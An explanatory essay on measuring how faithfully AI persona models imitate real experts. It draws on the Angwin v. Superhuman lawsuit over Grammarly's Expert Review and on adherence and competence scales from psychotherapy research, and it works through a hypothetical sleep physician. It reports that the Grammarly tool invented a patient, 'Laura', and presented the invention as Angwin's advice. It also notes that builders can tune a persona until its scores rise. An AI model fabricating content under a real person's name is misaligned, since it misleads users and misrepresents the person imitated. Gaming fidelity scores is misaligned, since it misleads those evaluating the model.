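# Measuring whether an AI persona stays faithful to the expert it imitates

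## Persona models of real experts and the idea of fidelity

A persona model is a language model set up to answer the way a particular real person, the source expert, would. Consultants, professors and chief executives have begun to run persona models of themselves, and at least one large company has imitated hundreds of people who never agreed to it. Fidelity is how closely the model's advice matches what the source expert would give, or would endorse after reading it. There is no agreed way to measure fidelity. The most useful tools come from psychotherapy research, where researchers have long had to check whether therapists deliver the treatment being studied. Researchers have tested the parts of such a measurement separately, mostly on schools of therapy or ordinary survey respondents, but combining them for one named expert is still largely a proposal.

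### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant with tens of millions of users, gave its paying subscribers a feature named Expert Review, which commented on their drafts in the names of real writers, scholars and journalists. The complaint in a later lawsuit, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes how the feature worked. After uploading a draft, the user saw a message that the software was finding experts to review it, then another that it was applying ideas from an expert such as Julia Angwin, with a line about her career. Short comments under her name then appeared beside particular passages. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted sample wording into the draft.

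The reviewers on offer included Stephen King and Neil deGrasse Tyson, as well as dead writers such as bell hooks. None of them appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). The product carried a disclaimer that the people named had not endorsed it. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes the wording from a Wired report in its post *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*.

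Angwin is an investigative journalist who founded the newsroom The Markup. She learned that she was one of the reviewers from a newsletter by another journalist, Casey Newton, who had also found himself in the tool. Some of the advice under her name was bland, such as a comment about sharpening the opening that she mentions in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026). In a New York Times essay that Language Log excerpts, she criticizes a sentence about Meta that the tool offered as her suggestion, finding it clunky and "weirdly unspecific". She said the edits made sentences "worse, more complex", in remarks that appear in Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026).

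The example that angered Angwin most came from a news article about hospital websites that passed sensitive health information to Facebook. Under her name, the tool suggested a new opening about a patient named Laura, who books an appointment online and unknowingly sends Facebook her reason for visiting. The tool had invented Laura, so a reporter who accepted the suggestion would have put a fabrication into a news story. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes Angwin calling this a deception that could end her career.

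Nobody outside the company knows how the software got from Angwin's journalism to Laura, but there is a plausible explanation. One of the comments in the complaint is "Lead with personal stake", and plenty of good reporting does open on one person's trouble. A model can pick up that habit from finished articles, but they don't show how a reporter found the patient and checked her story. The rule that the patient must be real is so basic that reporters rarely write it down, so an imitation that draws on their published work can easily miss it.

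These are a plaintiff's examples, taken from screenshots and videos that a friend sent her. Nobody has published a count of how much of the advice she would reject. Her lawyers write that Grammarly inferred from her work what she would advise, that it may have misinterpreted her writing or its context, and that she "may" disagree with the result. The Authors Guild goes further and asserts that in many cases the advice was something the real author would never say, but it gives no figures.

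Angwin filed her suit on 11 March 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, as a proposed class action for everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent. Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, announced the same day that it was disabling the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and called the experts' concern about misrepresentation valid, but told Times Higher Education that the legal claims had no merit and that the company would fight them. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists John G. Koeltl as the judge and, as of June 2026, listed no coverage after the filing.

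Even a ruling may not reveal much about fidelity. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their identity, from copyright, which concerns the copying of creative work. According to the complaint, California's version requires Angwin to show that the company used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. She does not have to show that the imitation was inaccurate, so even a flawless one could break the law.

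### A persona with its subject's approval

Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used Anthropic's Claude to build a persona model of himself from his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications, as The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes. He first used the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to help with drafts, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try ideas on it before bringing them to him.

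Allaire clearly consented to the model, and its source material is richer than an outsider could collect. But the evidence of its fidelity is thin, consisting only of his own impression that it captures how he thinks and writes. That impression is worth something, since he knows his own mind better than anyone, but he formed it while using the model as a drafting aid, on tasks he had chosen, and he saw every output. Employees ask it other things. Someone who drops a proposal because the persona's response was negative will never find out whether Allaire would have disliked it too.

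Other owners rely on the same sort of evidence. Adam Dorrell, who runs a software company, trained a double on about two million words of his content. He told The Straits Times that it seemed like magic, but this is only one person's first reaction.

### How builders make one

There are three common techniques, and builders often combine them.

The simplest way to build a persona is with a prompt. The builder writes instructions, placed before the user's question, that describe who the expert is, what they believe and what they refuse to recommend, perhaps with a few sample answers. The model itself is unchanged, so its only information about the expert comes from those instructions and from anything by or about the expert in its original training data. That data may include a great deal about a famous author but almost nothing about a specialist with one book and a clinic, in which case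 the model will fill the gaps with what people in that line of work usually say.

Retrieval adds a search step. Software cuts the expert's writings into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to an incoming question, finds the closest passages and places them in the prompt, so the model can use the expert's own words when it answers. Retrieval works best on topics the expert has written about, and can go wrong on other topics or when the closest passage states a view the expert has since abandoned.

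Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on the expert's texts or on pairs of questions and answers. The model then shows the expert's habits without being instructed to. But this training consists largely of predicting the next word, and most words in a text reflect the author's manner rather than their decisions. A fine-tuned model can therefore reproduce an expert's phrasing but be wrong about what they would recommend.

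The philosopher John Kaag took a more cautious approach for the company Rebind. He recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden*, and Rebind's chatbot quotes such commentary verbatim in its conversations with readers, as he explained to Times Higher Education. Because the words are his, the remaining check is whether the software picks a passage he would have thought relevant. This approach limits the range of questions the chatbot can address, since he can't have recorded a remark for every one. Most persona models compose new sentences, so somebody has to check the advice itself.

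A persona model of a named expert differs from a role prompt such as "you are a physicist", which names only a type. An answer to the role prompt can't misrepresent any individual, so it only has to be something a competent physicist might say. With a named person, an answer can be correct and still unfaithful, because that expert would have said something else. The points on which the expert disagrees with colleagues therefore matter most, and a model that falls back on the type is likely to miss them. Expert Review seems to have given Newton the kind of advice one would expect from the prompt "you are an editor". Legal Reader reports that he found its feedback so generic that he wondered why the company had gone to the trouble of using writers' names.

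### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about persona models tend to slide between four different complaints.

Whether a persona sounds like the expert is the easiest thing to notice and the easiest to be fooled by. Sarah Kessler, who wrote the Straits Times article, called Lennybot, the AI double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, with a made-up plan for a peanut brittle business. The voice sounded much like Rachitsky's. When she said her target customers were children, Lennybot disagreed and argued that she was really selling to their parents.

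A persona is faithful if it says what the expert would say, regardless of how closely its voice resembles the expert's. Kessler's call can't settle whether this persona does. The point about parents is sensible, but many business advisers would make it, and only Rachitsky knows whether he would have.

*Is the advice good?* Angwin objected to Laura on two grounds at once: she would never have suggested it, and it was terrible advice. In her case the two went together. They needn't. An expert can be wrong, and then a faithful persona will be wrong in the same way, while an unfaithful one may do the user a favour. (Whether faithful advice is good advice needs its own evidence.)

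Allaire consented to being imitated and Angwin didn't, but neither fact makes any answer more or less accurate. Consent is also easy to confuse with endorsement, which is the source expert's own judgement that they would stand behind a given answer. An expert consents to the use of their name, usually once and before the model has produced any answers, but can endorse an answer only after reading it. Kaag complained that Grammarly, by showing a scholar's name on the screen, implied an endorsement the scholar had never given.

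### What psychotherapy trials had to solve

Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients with depression to cognitive therapy, which works on habits of thought, or to another talking treatment, and finds no difference at the end. The treatments may be equally good. But the cognitive therapists may instead have spent most of their sessions being kind and listening, as they had always done, while the other therapists borrowed cognitive techniques when they got stuck. The trial would then have compared two similar mixtures, and nobody would know which treatment it had tested. A favourable result would be just as hard to interpret. A chemist can analyse the pill in a drug trial, but a talking treatment consists of what therapist and patient say to each other.

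Researchers responded by writing treatment manuals, which describe what the therapist should do, in what order, and what to leave out because it belongs to another approach. Aaron Beck and his colleagues published a manual for cognitive therapy of depression in 1979, and in the 1980s the US National Institute of Mental Health ran a large trial in which therapists worked from manuals for cognitive and interpersonal therapy. Raters can score recorded sessions against a manual, using scales that take some care to write.

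*Therapist Adherence and Competence in Psychotherapy Research* (2015), an encyclopedia chapter, defines adherence as the extent to which a therapist uses the specific techniques of a particular approach, and competence as the skill with which the therapist delivers them. A therapist may use every technique but do so clumsily and at the wrong moments, while a gifted listener may use none of them. The chapter treats both measures as essential to treatment integrity, another name for fidelity, and adds that their association with patient outcomes varies considerably between studies.

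The last two ideas are differentiation and drift. Differentiation is whether someone who hasn't been told which of two rival treatments was recorded can identify it. Drift is change over time, as when a therapist follows the manual closely after training but has returned to old habits by the thirtieth patient.

These terms apply fairly directly to persona models. The manual becomes a written account of one expert's method, specific enough that a stranger could use it to rate answers. Adherence is whether the persona does what that method prescribes and avoids what it forbids. Inventing the patient Laura was a failure of adherence because it broke a rule that Angwin holds to absolutely. Competence is how well the persona applies the method to the case at hand. Differentiation is whether a reader can tell the persona from the same model with no persona, and from personas of other experts. Newton's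 complaint suggests that Expert Review would have done badly on differentiation. Drift is a change in fidelity during a conversation, over months, or after the builder switches to a newer underlying model.

The analogy with therapy trials is weaker in one respect, because a trial's manual defines the treatment, while a manual of an expert's method only describes it. The expert can read that description and say that it's wrong or that she has since changed her mind. Ratings against the manual therefore need to be checked by asking the expert herself about the persona's answers, a step that therapy trials could mostly do without.

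### An invented example: Dr Vale

Dr Vale is a hypothetical sleep physician who treats adults with long-standing insomnia and has written a book and some eighty newsletter articles. With her agreement, her clinic has built a persona model of her from a prompt and retrieval over those writings, and patients ask it questions between appointments. Before the clinic relies on it, staff test it on 60 questions from patients' messages. They remove anything that would identify the patient and leave out every question that Vale has already answered in print, since the software could simply retrieve those answers.

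A patient writes that he wakes at three every night and lies awake until five, and asks whether he should get up. Many sleep physicians would tell him to leave the bed, do something quiet and come back when he is sleepy. Vale tells her patients to stay in bed and read by a dim light, because several of her older patients have fallen while walking around in the dark. If the persona tells him to get up, in Vale's warm and slightly bossy manner, the advice is reasonable and the voice is right, but the persona has failed on adherence.

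Suppose instead that the patient also mentions that he snores loudly and wakes up gasping, and the persona still gives Vale's advice about the book and the dim light. Vale would have noticed the symptoms and sent him for a sleep apnoea test before discussing anything else. The persona has used Vale's own technique on the wrong patient, which is a failure of competence.

The mix of questions also matters. If Vale's advice is roughly what most of her colleagues would give on 45 of the 60 questions, but not on the other 15, a model with no information about her would agree with her on 45, or 75 per cent, by always giving the standard advice. A persona that agrees with her on 48, or 80 per cent, matches only three more of her answers than that model does. Differentiation therefore has to be measured on the 15 questions where her advice isn't standard.

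A patient may also argue with the persona. He has read that one should never lie awake in bed, his sister's doctor agrees, and he repeats the point in message after message. If the persona holds to Vale's view four times and gives way on the fifth, it is no longer faithful, and a test of 60 single questions would not detect the change.

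## Writing a manual and a rating scale for one expert

Staff at Dr Vale's clinic can't score her persona for adherence until somebody has written down what she does. They need a manual, and a rating scale that divides it into items a rater can score one at a time. Her book can't serve as the manual, because she wrote it to help people sleep and left out whatever seemed too obvious to include.

### From cases to rules

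Psychotherapy researchers usually start from existing manuals. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* built an adherence scale from the techniques that recurred across several manuals used in Swedish clinics. Gutermann, Schreiber and colleagues (2015), in *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy*, drew mainly on the manual for one treatment, designed for adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder after abuse.

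Vale has no manual, so the clinic has to write one. Her past cases are a better starting point than her principles. If asked for her principles, she will say that she listens to the patient and looks for the cause, which doesn't help a rater because any decent doctor does the same. The staff collect 40 of her old replies to patients, including some that surprised a colleague. These must not include replies to any of the 60 questions that will later test the persona, or the manual would be tailored to the test.

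An interviewer then takes her through the cases and asks what she noticed, what else she considered and which fact would have changed her answer. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed such interviews in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, who often said they didn't make decisions. Asking what would have changed the answer tends to be most productive. For example, Vale told a woman of 71 to stay in bed and read by a dim light. When the interviewer asks whether she would tell a man of 30 the same, she says he can get up if he likes, because he isn't going to break a hip. None of her eighty newsletter articles mentions that exception, because it had never occurred to her that anyone would need to be told.

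For each rule, the interviewer records the situation, what Vale does, the exceptions and her reason. The reason helps a rater judge cases that nobody foresaw. Vale then corrects the draft. The interviewer can test it by giving twenty new cases to Vale and to a colleague who has only the manual, then comparing their answers. This is a better check than having Vale read and approve the draft, since sensible rules all look right on the page. Where the answers differ, the rule may be wrong, an exception may be missing, or Vale may have been inconsistent, and she can often tell which.

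A school of therapy has more experts who can review the items on a scale. Gutermann and colleagues had three experts rate the relevance and appropriateness of every item from 0 to 3, although all three were also co-authors of the paper. For a scale covering acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), O'Neill, Latchford and McCracken (2019), in *The development of the Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Fidelity Measure (ACT-FM)*, asked 13 experts to rate draft items, comment on them and propose new ones over three rounds. A panel like that smooths out individual quirks, which suits a scale for a whole school, but a clinic writing a persona manual is trying to record those quirks and has only one expert to consult.

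### From rules to items

An adherence item should describe something a rater can find in the text. Raters using the Comparative Psychotherapy Process Scale (CPPS), a list of therapist techniques used to describe therapy sessions, look for evidence that an action occurred and try not to judge how well the therapist did it.

Writing a manual and a rating scale is harder than it looks. Mentalization-based treatment aims to help people understand their own and others' states of mind, and its first adherence scale had 17 items. Yirmiya, Marjoribanks and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing mentalization in practice*, report that raters often disagreed about what counted as an intervention against "pretend mode" and rarely saw the "stop and rewind" technique. The newer scale has six broad domains, and raters note particular interventions only as evidence for a domain score.

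Broad domains helped the raters agree, but they would weaken a persona test. If Vale's raters gave a single score for "advice about the night", it would hide whether the persona gave her advice about dim light, because the score would also cover things every sleep physician recommends. Her unusual rules need their own items, even if some come up in only five of the 60 questions.

Each item also has to say when it applies. Some trials use a separate checklist for each session, which works if every patient gets the same steps in the same order. Gutermann and colleagues studied a flexible treatment, where nobody can know in advance what a session will need, so they wrote items that raters could apply to any session. Vale's persona needs items like these because patients will ask it questions in any order.

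The next step is to pilot the draft. Two developers of the trauma scales scored ten recordings, discussed problems with the draft, reworded some items and kept those recordings out of the later analysis. Vale's staff do the same with ten replies from the persona. One draft item is "asks for a sleep diary", and they find that a reply can earn full marks on it by requesting a diary from a patient who has just pasted in two weeks of one, so they add "unless the patient has supplied one".

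However, both pilot raters for the trauma scales had treated patients with this therapy, and its developers had trained them for 46 hours. *Adherence & Competence*, from the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, sets a more modest standard, that most people with enough training should be able to understand the scoring manual. It also advises adapting wording from scales that other trials have already tested. Vale's staff can borrow a scale's format this way, but not its content. To learn whether someone outside sleep medicine can use their manual, they have to give it to such a person and look at the scores.

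### Four types of item

*Testing the integrity of a psychotherapy protocol* (Waltz, Addis and colleagues, 1993) reviewed how trials checked that therapists had followed their manuals, and recommended improvements. It sorted what a therapist might do into four types: essential and unique to the treatment, essential but shared with other treatments, compatible with the treatment but not required, and forbidden. The scheme needs little change to fit a single expert, and leaving out any of the types distorts the score.

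Items that are both essential and unique identify the expert. One of Vale's is staying in bed with a book and a dim light. Such items usually cover only a small part of what a practitioner does. *The role of therapists' treatment adherence, professional experience, therapeutic alliance* (2014) reports that, across eight kinds of psychotherapy, between 4.2 and 27.8 per cent of therapists' interventions were specific to the therapy they practised, 50 to 73 per cent were common to all therapies, and roughly 18 to 27 per cent came from other approaches. A scale that weighted every intervention equally would therefore do little to show which therapy the patient was getting.

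Essential but shared items cover what both Vale and her colleagues insist on, such as the test for sleep apnoea. A persona that left this out would be a poor imitation of her, however many of her quirks it reproduced. But a model can earn many of the points for shared items without any information about her. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate a small language model instructed only to be a professional, colloquial and concise therapist in cognitive behavioural therapy. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the model got 0.38 for warmth and professionalism, which every therapist should have, but 0.04 for setting an agenda, which cognitive therapists in particular insist on. Vale's staff should therefore report her unique items separately from the shared ones.

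Listing compatible items on the scale helps raters score them consistently, even though they earn no points. Suppose the persona suggests a breathing exercise, which Vale doesn't mind but rarely mentions. If the scale has no entry for breathing exercises, one rater will treat the suggestion as a mistake and another will give credit because it sounds helpful. Their scores will then look like disagreement about the persona. Recording compatible advice also reveals dilution, where a page of harmless tips contains only one sentence of Vale's own advice.

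Items describing forbidden behaviour help raters detect when one approach has been mixed with another. At least four treatments for borderline personality disorder have had some success in trials, each with a different account of why it works, and *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* treats integrity as the presence of a treatment's own processes and the absence of those belonging to the others. Scales differ in how much they cover forbidden behaviour. Gutermann and colleagues have one item for interventions borrowed from other therapies, whereas the 25 items of the ACT measure cover behaviour both consistent and inconsistent with the therapy, according to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science. A persona probably needs more forbidden items than a therapist does, because a therapist trained in one school may know rival techniques only slightly,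 while the model underneath the persona was trained on many copies of the standard advice on insomnia.

### What existing scales do about adherence and competence

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote in 1980, has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6. Six cover general skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five are more specific to cognitive therapy: guided discovery (using questions to help patients reach their own conclusions), focusing on key thoughts or behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework. Written descriptions, called anchors, define the scores 0, 2, 4 and 6, and raters use the odd numbers for sessions that fall between two anchors.

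*Measuring Verbal Psychotherapeutic Techniques* lists this as a scale of competence, while Huang and colleagues use it for both adherence and competence. The agenda item shows why both readings are possible, since the step from 0 to 2 depends mostly on whether the therapist set an agenda, and the higher scores depend on how well the therapist did it. A therapist who sets no agenda gets 0, and one who sets a vague or incomplete agenda gets 2. For a 4, therapist and patient must agree on an agenda with specific target problems. For a 6, the agenda must also suit the available time, and the therapist must establish priorities and follow the agenda.

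On other items, a low score can reflect bad conduct rather than a missing technique. A 0 for interpersonal effectiveness, for example, means that the therapist seemed hostile or demeaning. The total of the 11 scores doesn't show how much of a shortfall came from omissions and how much from clumsiness. A clinic needs to know which it was, because the two problems need different fixes. If the persona never mentions the dim light, the builder can add the rule to its prompt, but adding it again won't help a persona that already uses the rule on the wrong patients.

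The Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, or CTS-Psy, divides therapist behaviour much more finely than the older scale. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its 60 items, which fall into ten categories of six. The older scale has a single homework item, while this one has separate items for reviewing last week's homework, summarising what came of it, assigning something appropriate, explaining the rationale, giving clear details, and asking whether the client expects problems. Raters write 1 if the therapist rightly included the behaviour, 0 if they wrongly left it out and 9 if they rightly left it out. A 9 counts the same as a 1 in the final score.

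Most of these items concern adherence. Words such as "appropriate" bring in some judgment of competence, but the items don't distinguish degrees of skill, so a therapist who mumbles through the rationale for the homework earns the same 1 as one who explains it well. A therapist could also earn credit on some items by saying nothing, such as the one for not negating the client's point of view.

The feature most worth copying is the credit for rightly leaving something out, since Vale shouldn't ask for a sleep diary from somebody who only wants to know whether the clinic is open on Friday. This credit is also easy to get wrong. In the trial that Pillai and colleagues studied, the manual called for social skills training in weeks 7 and 8. The average score on the six social skills items was 1.30 in the first six weeks and about 3.22 in the last two. The researchers used a language model to do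 the scoring, and they take this rise as evidence that the scores track the manual. But a therapist who rightly left the training for later should have earned all six points in week 3. The low early scores suggest that the model scored most of these absences as failures, whatever the code for them was supposed to mean.

Yirmiya and colleagues describe a scale that combines quantity and skill in one score for each domain. Raters score the domain from 1 to 7 according to how often and how extensively the therapist used its techniques, then add or subtract up to one point for skill. They subtract up to a point if the therapist left out a domain that the session needed, and add half a point for skilful restraint. Skill can therefore change a domain score by two points and quantity by six, so a mediocre therapist who uses the techniques a lot can outscore a skilful one who uses them less.

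Other scales keep the scores for adherence and competence separate. On the Cognitive Therapy Adherence-Competence Scale, which *Measuring Verbal Psychotherapeutic Techniques* also describes, raters give each of 21 items two seven-point scores, one for adherence and one for competence. Raters using the Yale Adherence and Competence Scale, developed for addiction treatments, also score each item twice, for how much the therapist did something and how well. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012), raters gave one overall score for adherence, ignoring quality, and 16 scores for competence, on items that the researchers had partly adapted from the general cognitive therapy scale.

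Raters may not judge adherence and competence separately, even when the form has a column for each. Gutermann and colleagues cite correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 between the two in earlier studies, and suspect that raters have trouble telling them apart. In their own data, the competence items strongly tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely items move together, was 0.96), while the adherence items did so much less (0.59). Perhaps therapists who are good at one skill are good at the others, or perhaps raters form one overall impression of a therapist and base every competence score on it. As a precaution, the raters recorded how much they liked the therapist after ten minutes and then tried to keep that out of their scores. Vale's staff could do the same for the persona's voice, which people will probably like.

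### Six items for Dr Vale

A full manual for Vale might yield thirty or forty items, but these six cover all four types. A rater scores a reply 1 if it falls between the two descriptions.

| Item | Type | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient over fifty who lies awake at night to stay in bed and read by a dim light | Essential and unique | Recommends both | Tells the patient to get up, or ignores the time awake |
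| Recommends one change of habit, for two weeks | Essential and unique | One change, with the two weeks stated | Several changes at once |
| Asks for a sleep diary before advising on time in bed, unless the patient has supplied one | Essential but shared | Waits for the diary | Advises on bedtimes without it |
| Sends a patient who snores loudly and wakes gasping for an apnoea test before anything else | Essential but shared | Puts the test first | Doesn't mention a test |
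| Suggests a breathing or relaxation exercise | Compatible | No score: the rater notes it | No score |
| Gives a number of hours of sleep to aim for | Forbidden | No score: the rater reports a breach | No score |

Target hours are banned because Vale believes that patients with a target spend the night watching the clock. Telling an older patient to get up isn't listed as a separate forbidden item because it already scores 0 on the dim-light item, and listing it would count the same mistake twice. Breaches are left out of the total because a blank reply would otherwise earn points for avoiding them.

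The staff decide which items a question calls for before anybody sees the persona's reply, to avoid the trouble with the social skills items. Otherwise a rater who notices that something is missing will be tempted to decide it wasn't needed.

Suppose a 71-year-old woman writes that she wakes at three every night and stays in bed until five, reading a thriller she can't put down. She asks whether she should get up, and whether she should go to bed later. Only the items on the dim light, the single change and the diary apply to her message, so a reply can score at most 6.

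One reply tells her to take a dull magazine to the living room until she feels sleepy, to go to bed an hour later and to give up coffee after lunch. It scores 0 on all three items, with no breach. The advice isn't Vale's, though many sleep physicians would be happy with it and it also deals with the thriller.

Another reply tells her to stay in bed and read by a dim light, change nothing else for two weeks, and keep a sleep diary so that they can discuss her bedtime afterwards. This scores 6 out of 6, again with no breach, but it's bad advice. Vale recommends reading because a dull book lets a drowsy person drift off, whereas this patient has told the persona that her book is keeping her awake.

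The competence score should reflect that. Vale's staff use a separate scale from 0 to 6 and, like Young and Beck, describe only the even numbers. A 0 means the reply would harm the patient or ignores her problem. A 2 means the reply uses Vale's technique but overlooks something in the message that would have changed how Vale used it, as the second reply does. For a 4, the reply must fit the main facts, and for a 6 it must also pick up on whatever Vale would have noticed.

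Ginzburg and colleagues argue that competence presupposes a fair amount of adherence, since nobody can carry out a treatment well without using its procedures. *Intervention Integrity in Mindfulness-Based Research* holds that neither presupposes the other. The two positions are closer than they sound, because "competence" can mean skill in one particular treatment or skill in general. The first meaning is the useful one for a persona, so a rater should leave the competence score blank when a reply doesn't use Vale's method. The living-room reply should therefore get no competence score, because giving it a 5 for good sense would reward the persona for general skill rather than skill in Vale's method.

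### What one person's manual can miss

A school of therapy has to be teachable to outlast its founder, so much of it is already in words by the time anyone writes a rating scale. An individual expert doesn't have to put her judgement into words. Vale may suspect depression from a message saying that everything is fine without being able to identify the phrase that alerted her. If she can't describe the cue, the manual won't contain it, and a persona that always misses it can still get full marks for adherence.

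Interviewing Vale harder may make things worse, because people are good at producing reasons, including ones that didn't drive their choices. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining why. Vale's account of why she sent a patient for tests could be wrong in the same way. The twenty fresh cases offer some protection, since a false reason will tend to predict a wrong answer eventually. They also give a rough idea of how much the manual is missing. If a colleague using it reaches Vale's answer on 17 of the 20, the other three probably depend on judgement she hasn't put into words.

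Where she can't state a rule, the manual can include the cases themselves, and raters can judge whether a new message resembles them. The manual could also describe her ideal session instead of giving rules. *Using psychodynamic cognitive behavioral and control mastery prototypes to predict change* points out that many therapists in private practice have no manual but do have a coherent picture of how therapy should go. The psychologists Stuart Ablon and Enrico Jones showed that raters can score sessions against such a picture. The raters use a standard list of statements about what happens in therapy, and compare the profile of an actual session with that of an ideal one. Vale could mark which statements in such a list are most and least like her, which is easier than inventing rules. But no standard list is likely to mention dim lights, so this method would capture her general manner better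 than the ways she differs from her colleagues.

Exceptions also matter more when a manual describes one person rather than a school. A school can treat a therapist's rare departures from its manual as noise, but the persona is supposed to reproduce Vale's departures from her usual rules. If the manual contained only those rules, raters would mark the persona down for making the same exceptions she does. Yet each exception makes the manual longer and gives raters more room to disagree, so the staff have to limit how many they include. They should first include exceptions that affect a patient's safety, even if they are rare, and then those that come up often.

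A manual also goes out of date. Yirmiya and colleagues developed their scale partly because the treatment's founders had published a new clinical manual, which made the old scale obsolete. That happens to a school every few years, but Vale might change her mind after one conference, so her manual needs a date.

### Rigidity

Clinicians have long complained that manuals reward the wrong therapists. A rater with a checklist will give a therapist credit for reviewing the homework even if the patient has just said that his father died. The problem is worse for builders of personas, because they can adjust the software until its scores go up. They could end up with a Vale persona that mentions the dim light to everyone.

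The psychologist Philip Kendall and his colleagues, who wrote a widely used manual for treating anxious children, call their answer "flexibility within fidelity". The therapist keeps the parts of the treatment that are supposed to make it effective and varies the examples, pace and activities to suit the child. On this view, the therapist who carries on with the homework has misread the manual.

You can build that into a scale. *Development and Testing of a Novel Measure to Assess Fidelity of Implementation* describes one for conversations between specialist cancer nurses and their patients. A nurse who leaves out a component of the conversation gets 0 for it. One who covers it gets 2, but only 1 if she stuck too strictly to the manual and ignored a concern the patient had already raised. But a nurse also gets 1 if she covers the component without showing the personal qualities on a separate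 list, such as warmth, so you can't tell from the score alone whether she was rigid or cold. Vale's separate competence scale avoids this, and the reply about the thriller showed how it deals with rigidity.

Kendall's answer also depends on somebody having decided which parts are fixed, because otherwise a builder can excuse any lapse as flexibility. The four item types settle much of this in advance. The persona must respect the essential and forbidden items, and is free with the compatible ones. But some replies are still hard to score. Suppose a patient of 80 is nearly blind, and the persona suggests that he stay in bed with an audiobook at low volume. The reply loses a point under the item's wording, because he should be reading by a dim light. But the manual gives preventing falls as the reason for the item, and the audiobook does that just as well. A rater can argue for either score,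 and only Vale can say whether the suggestion is one Vale would have made.

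## Training human raters and measuring their agreement

If cases like the audiobook reply are common, the persona's score will depend on who rates its answers. Before Vale's staff can trust any score, they have to find suitable raters and measure how closely they agree.

### Why the builder can't be the rater

The person who built the persona is the cheapest rater, and the staff could also ask the persona whether it followed Vale's method. Therapy clinics often rely on self-reports too. In the survey *Characterizing Fidelity Monitoring Practices in Community Behavioral Health Care*, 59 per cent of respondents whose agencies monitored fidelity said that clinicians reported on themselves, and only 12 per cent said that the agency used session recordings.

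Project FACTS, a randomised trial in Philadelphia, tested how well therapists' self-reports measure fidelity. Beidas, Maclean and colleagues (2016) described the plan in *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods*. They expected self-report to do worst, because therapists may not know the technical name for what they did, may want to look good, or may forget. To test it fairly, they gave therapists a definition of every technique, half an hour of training, and 48 hours after the session to fill in the form.

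In *A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence* (2022), Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues randomly assigned 126 clinicians who treated young people to one of three ways of measuring how much cognitive behavioural therapy they had delivered: reporting on their own sessions, talking a session through in an interview with the client's chart at hand, or acting out what they had done in a role-play. Raters also scored recordings of the same sessions. The self-reports and interviews overstated how much of the therapy the clinicians had delivered, while the role-plays gave scores comparable with those from the recordings.

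In *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, Schriger, Marcus and colleagues (2024) examined 100 sessions from the self-report group. Clinicians reported using a median of 7 out of 12 techniques per session, while raters counted a median of 3. Subtracting four from each clinician's count wouldn't correct the overstatement, because the error varied with the clinician. Clinicians with more years of experience reported using more techniques, but raters heard fewer from them.

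Family therapists did better in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026). Across the whole sample, their total scores for their own sessions didn't differ significantly from the observers', though errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. On a scale from 0 to 4, the therapists gave themselves an average of 2.66 for exploring the family's core themes, while observers gave them 1.70. For work on communication, they gave themselves 2.62 and the observers gave them 3.21. Marino and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that therapists scored what they had meant to do. A persona's builder can easily make the same mistake, because she knows which rules she put in the prompt and may read them into a vague reply.

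Self-report can also produce high fidelity scores. In *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of a treatment in which patients talk to a digital embodiment of a voice they hear. Using checklists, the therapists rated their own fidelity to the manual at 92 and 93 per cent, while an expert rated their competence at 80 and 77 per cent. Only the competence ratings came from someone other than the therapists, but fidelity and competence are different measures, so the gap doesn't show how much the therapists exaggerated.

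Patients can't replace trained raters. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, patients rated their therapists' adherence even higher than the therapists did, and the two sets of ratings showed no agreement. A patient who likes the Vale persona's answer can't know whether Vale would have given it.

Therapy researchers settle for self-report because recording sessions and listening to them is expensive. Vale's clinic doesn't need to rely on it, since the persona's replies are already in writing and take minutes to read.

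### Choosing and preparing the raters

Connolly Gibbons, Mack and colleagues (2014) provide a good model in *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder*, a trial at a community clinic near Philadelphia. Four graduate students trained in cognitive therapy scored the cognitive sessions, and another four scored the dynamic sessions, in which therapists explore recurring patterns in a patient's relationships. The students practised on four training cases until their scores were reliable, then met every month to recalibrate. Three judges independently rated one early session from each patient.

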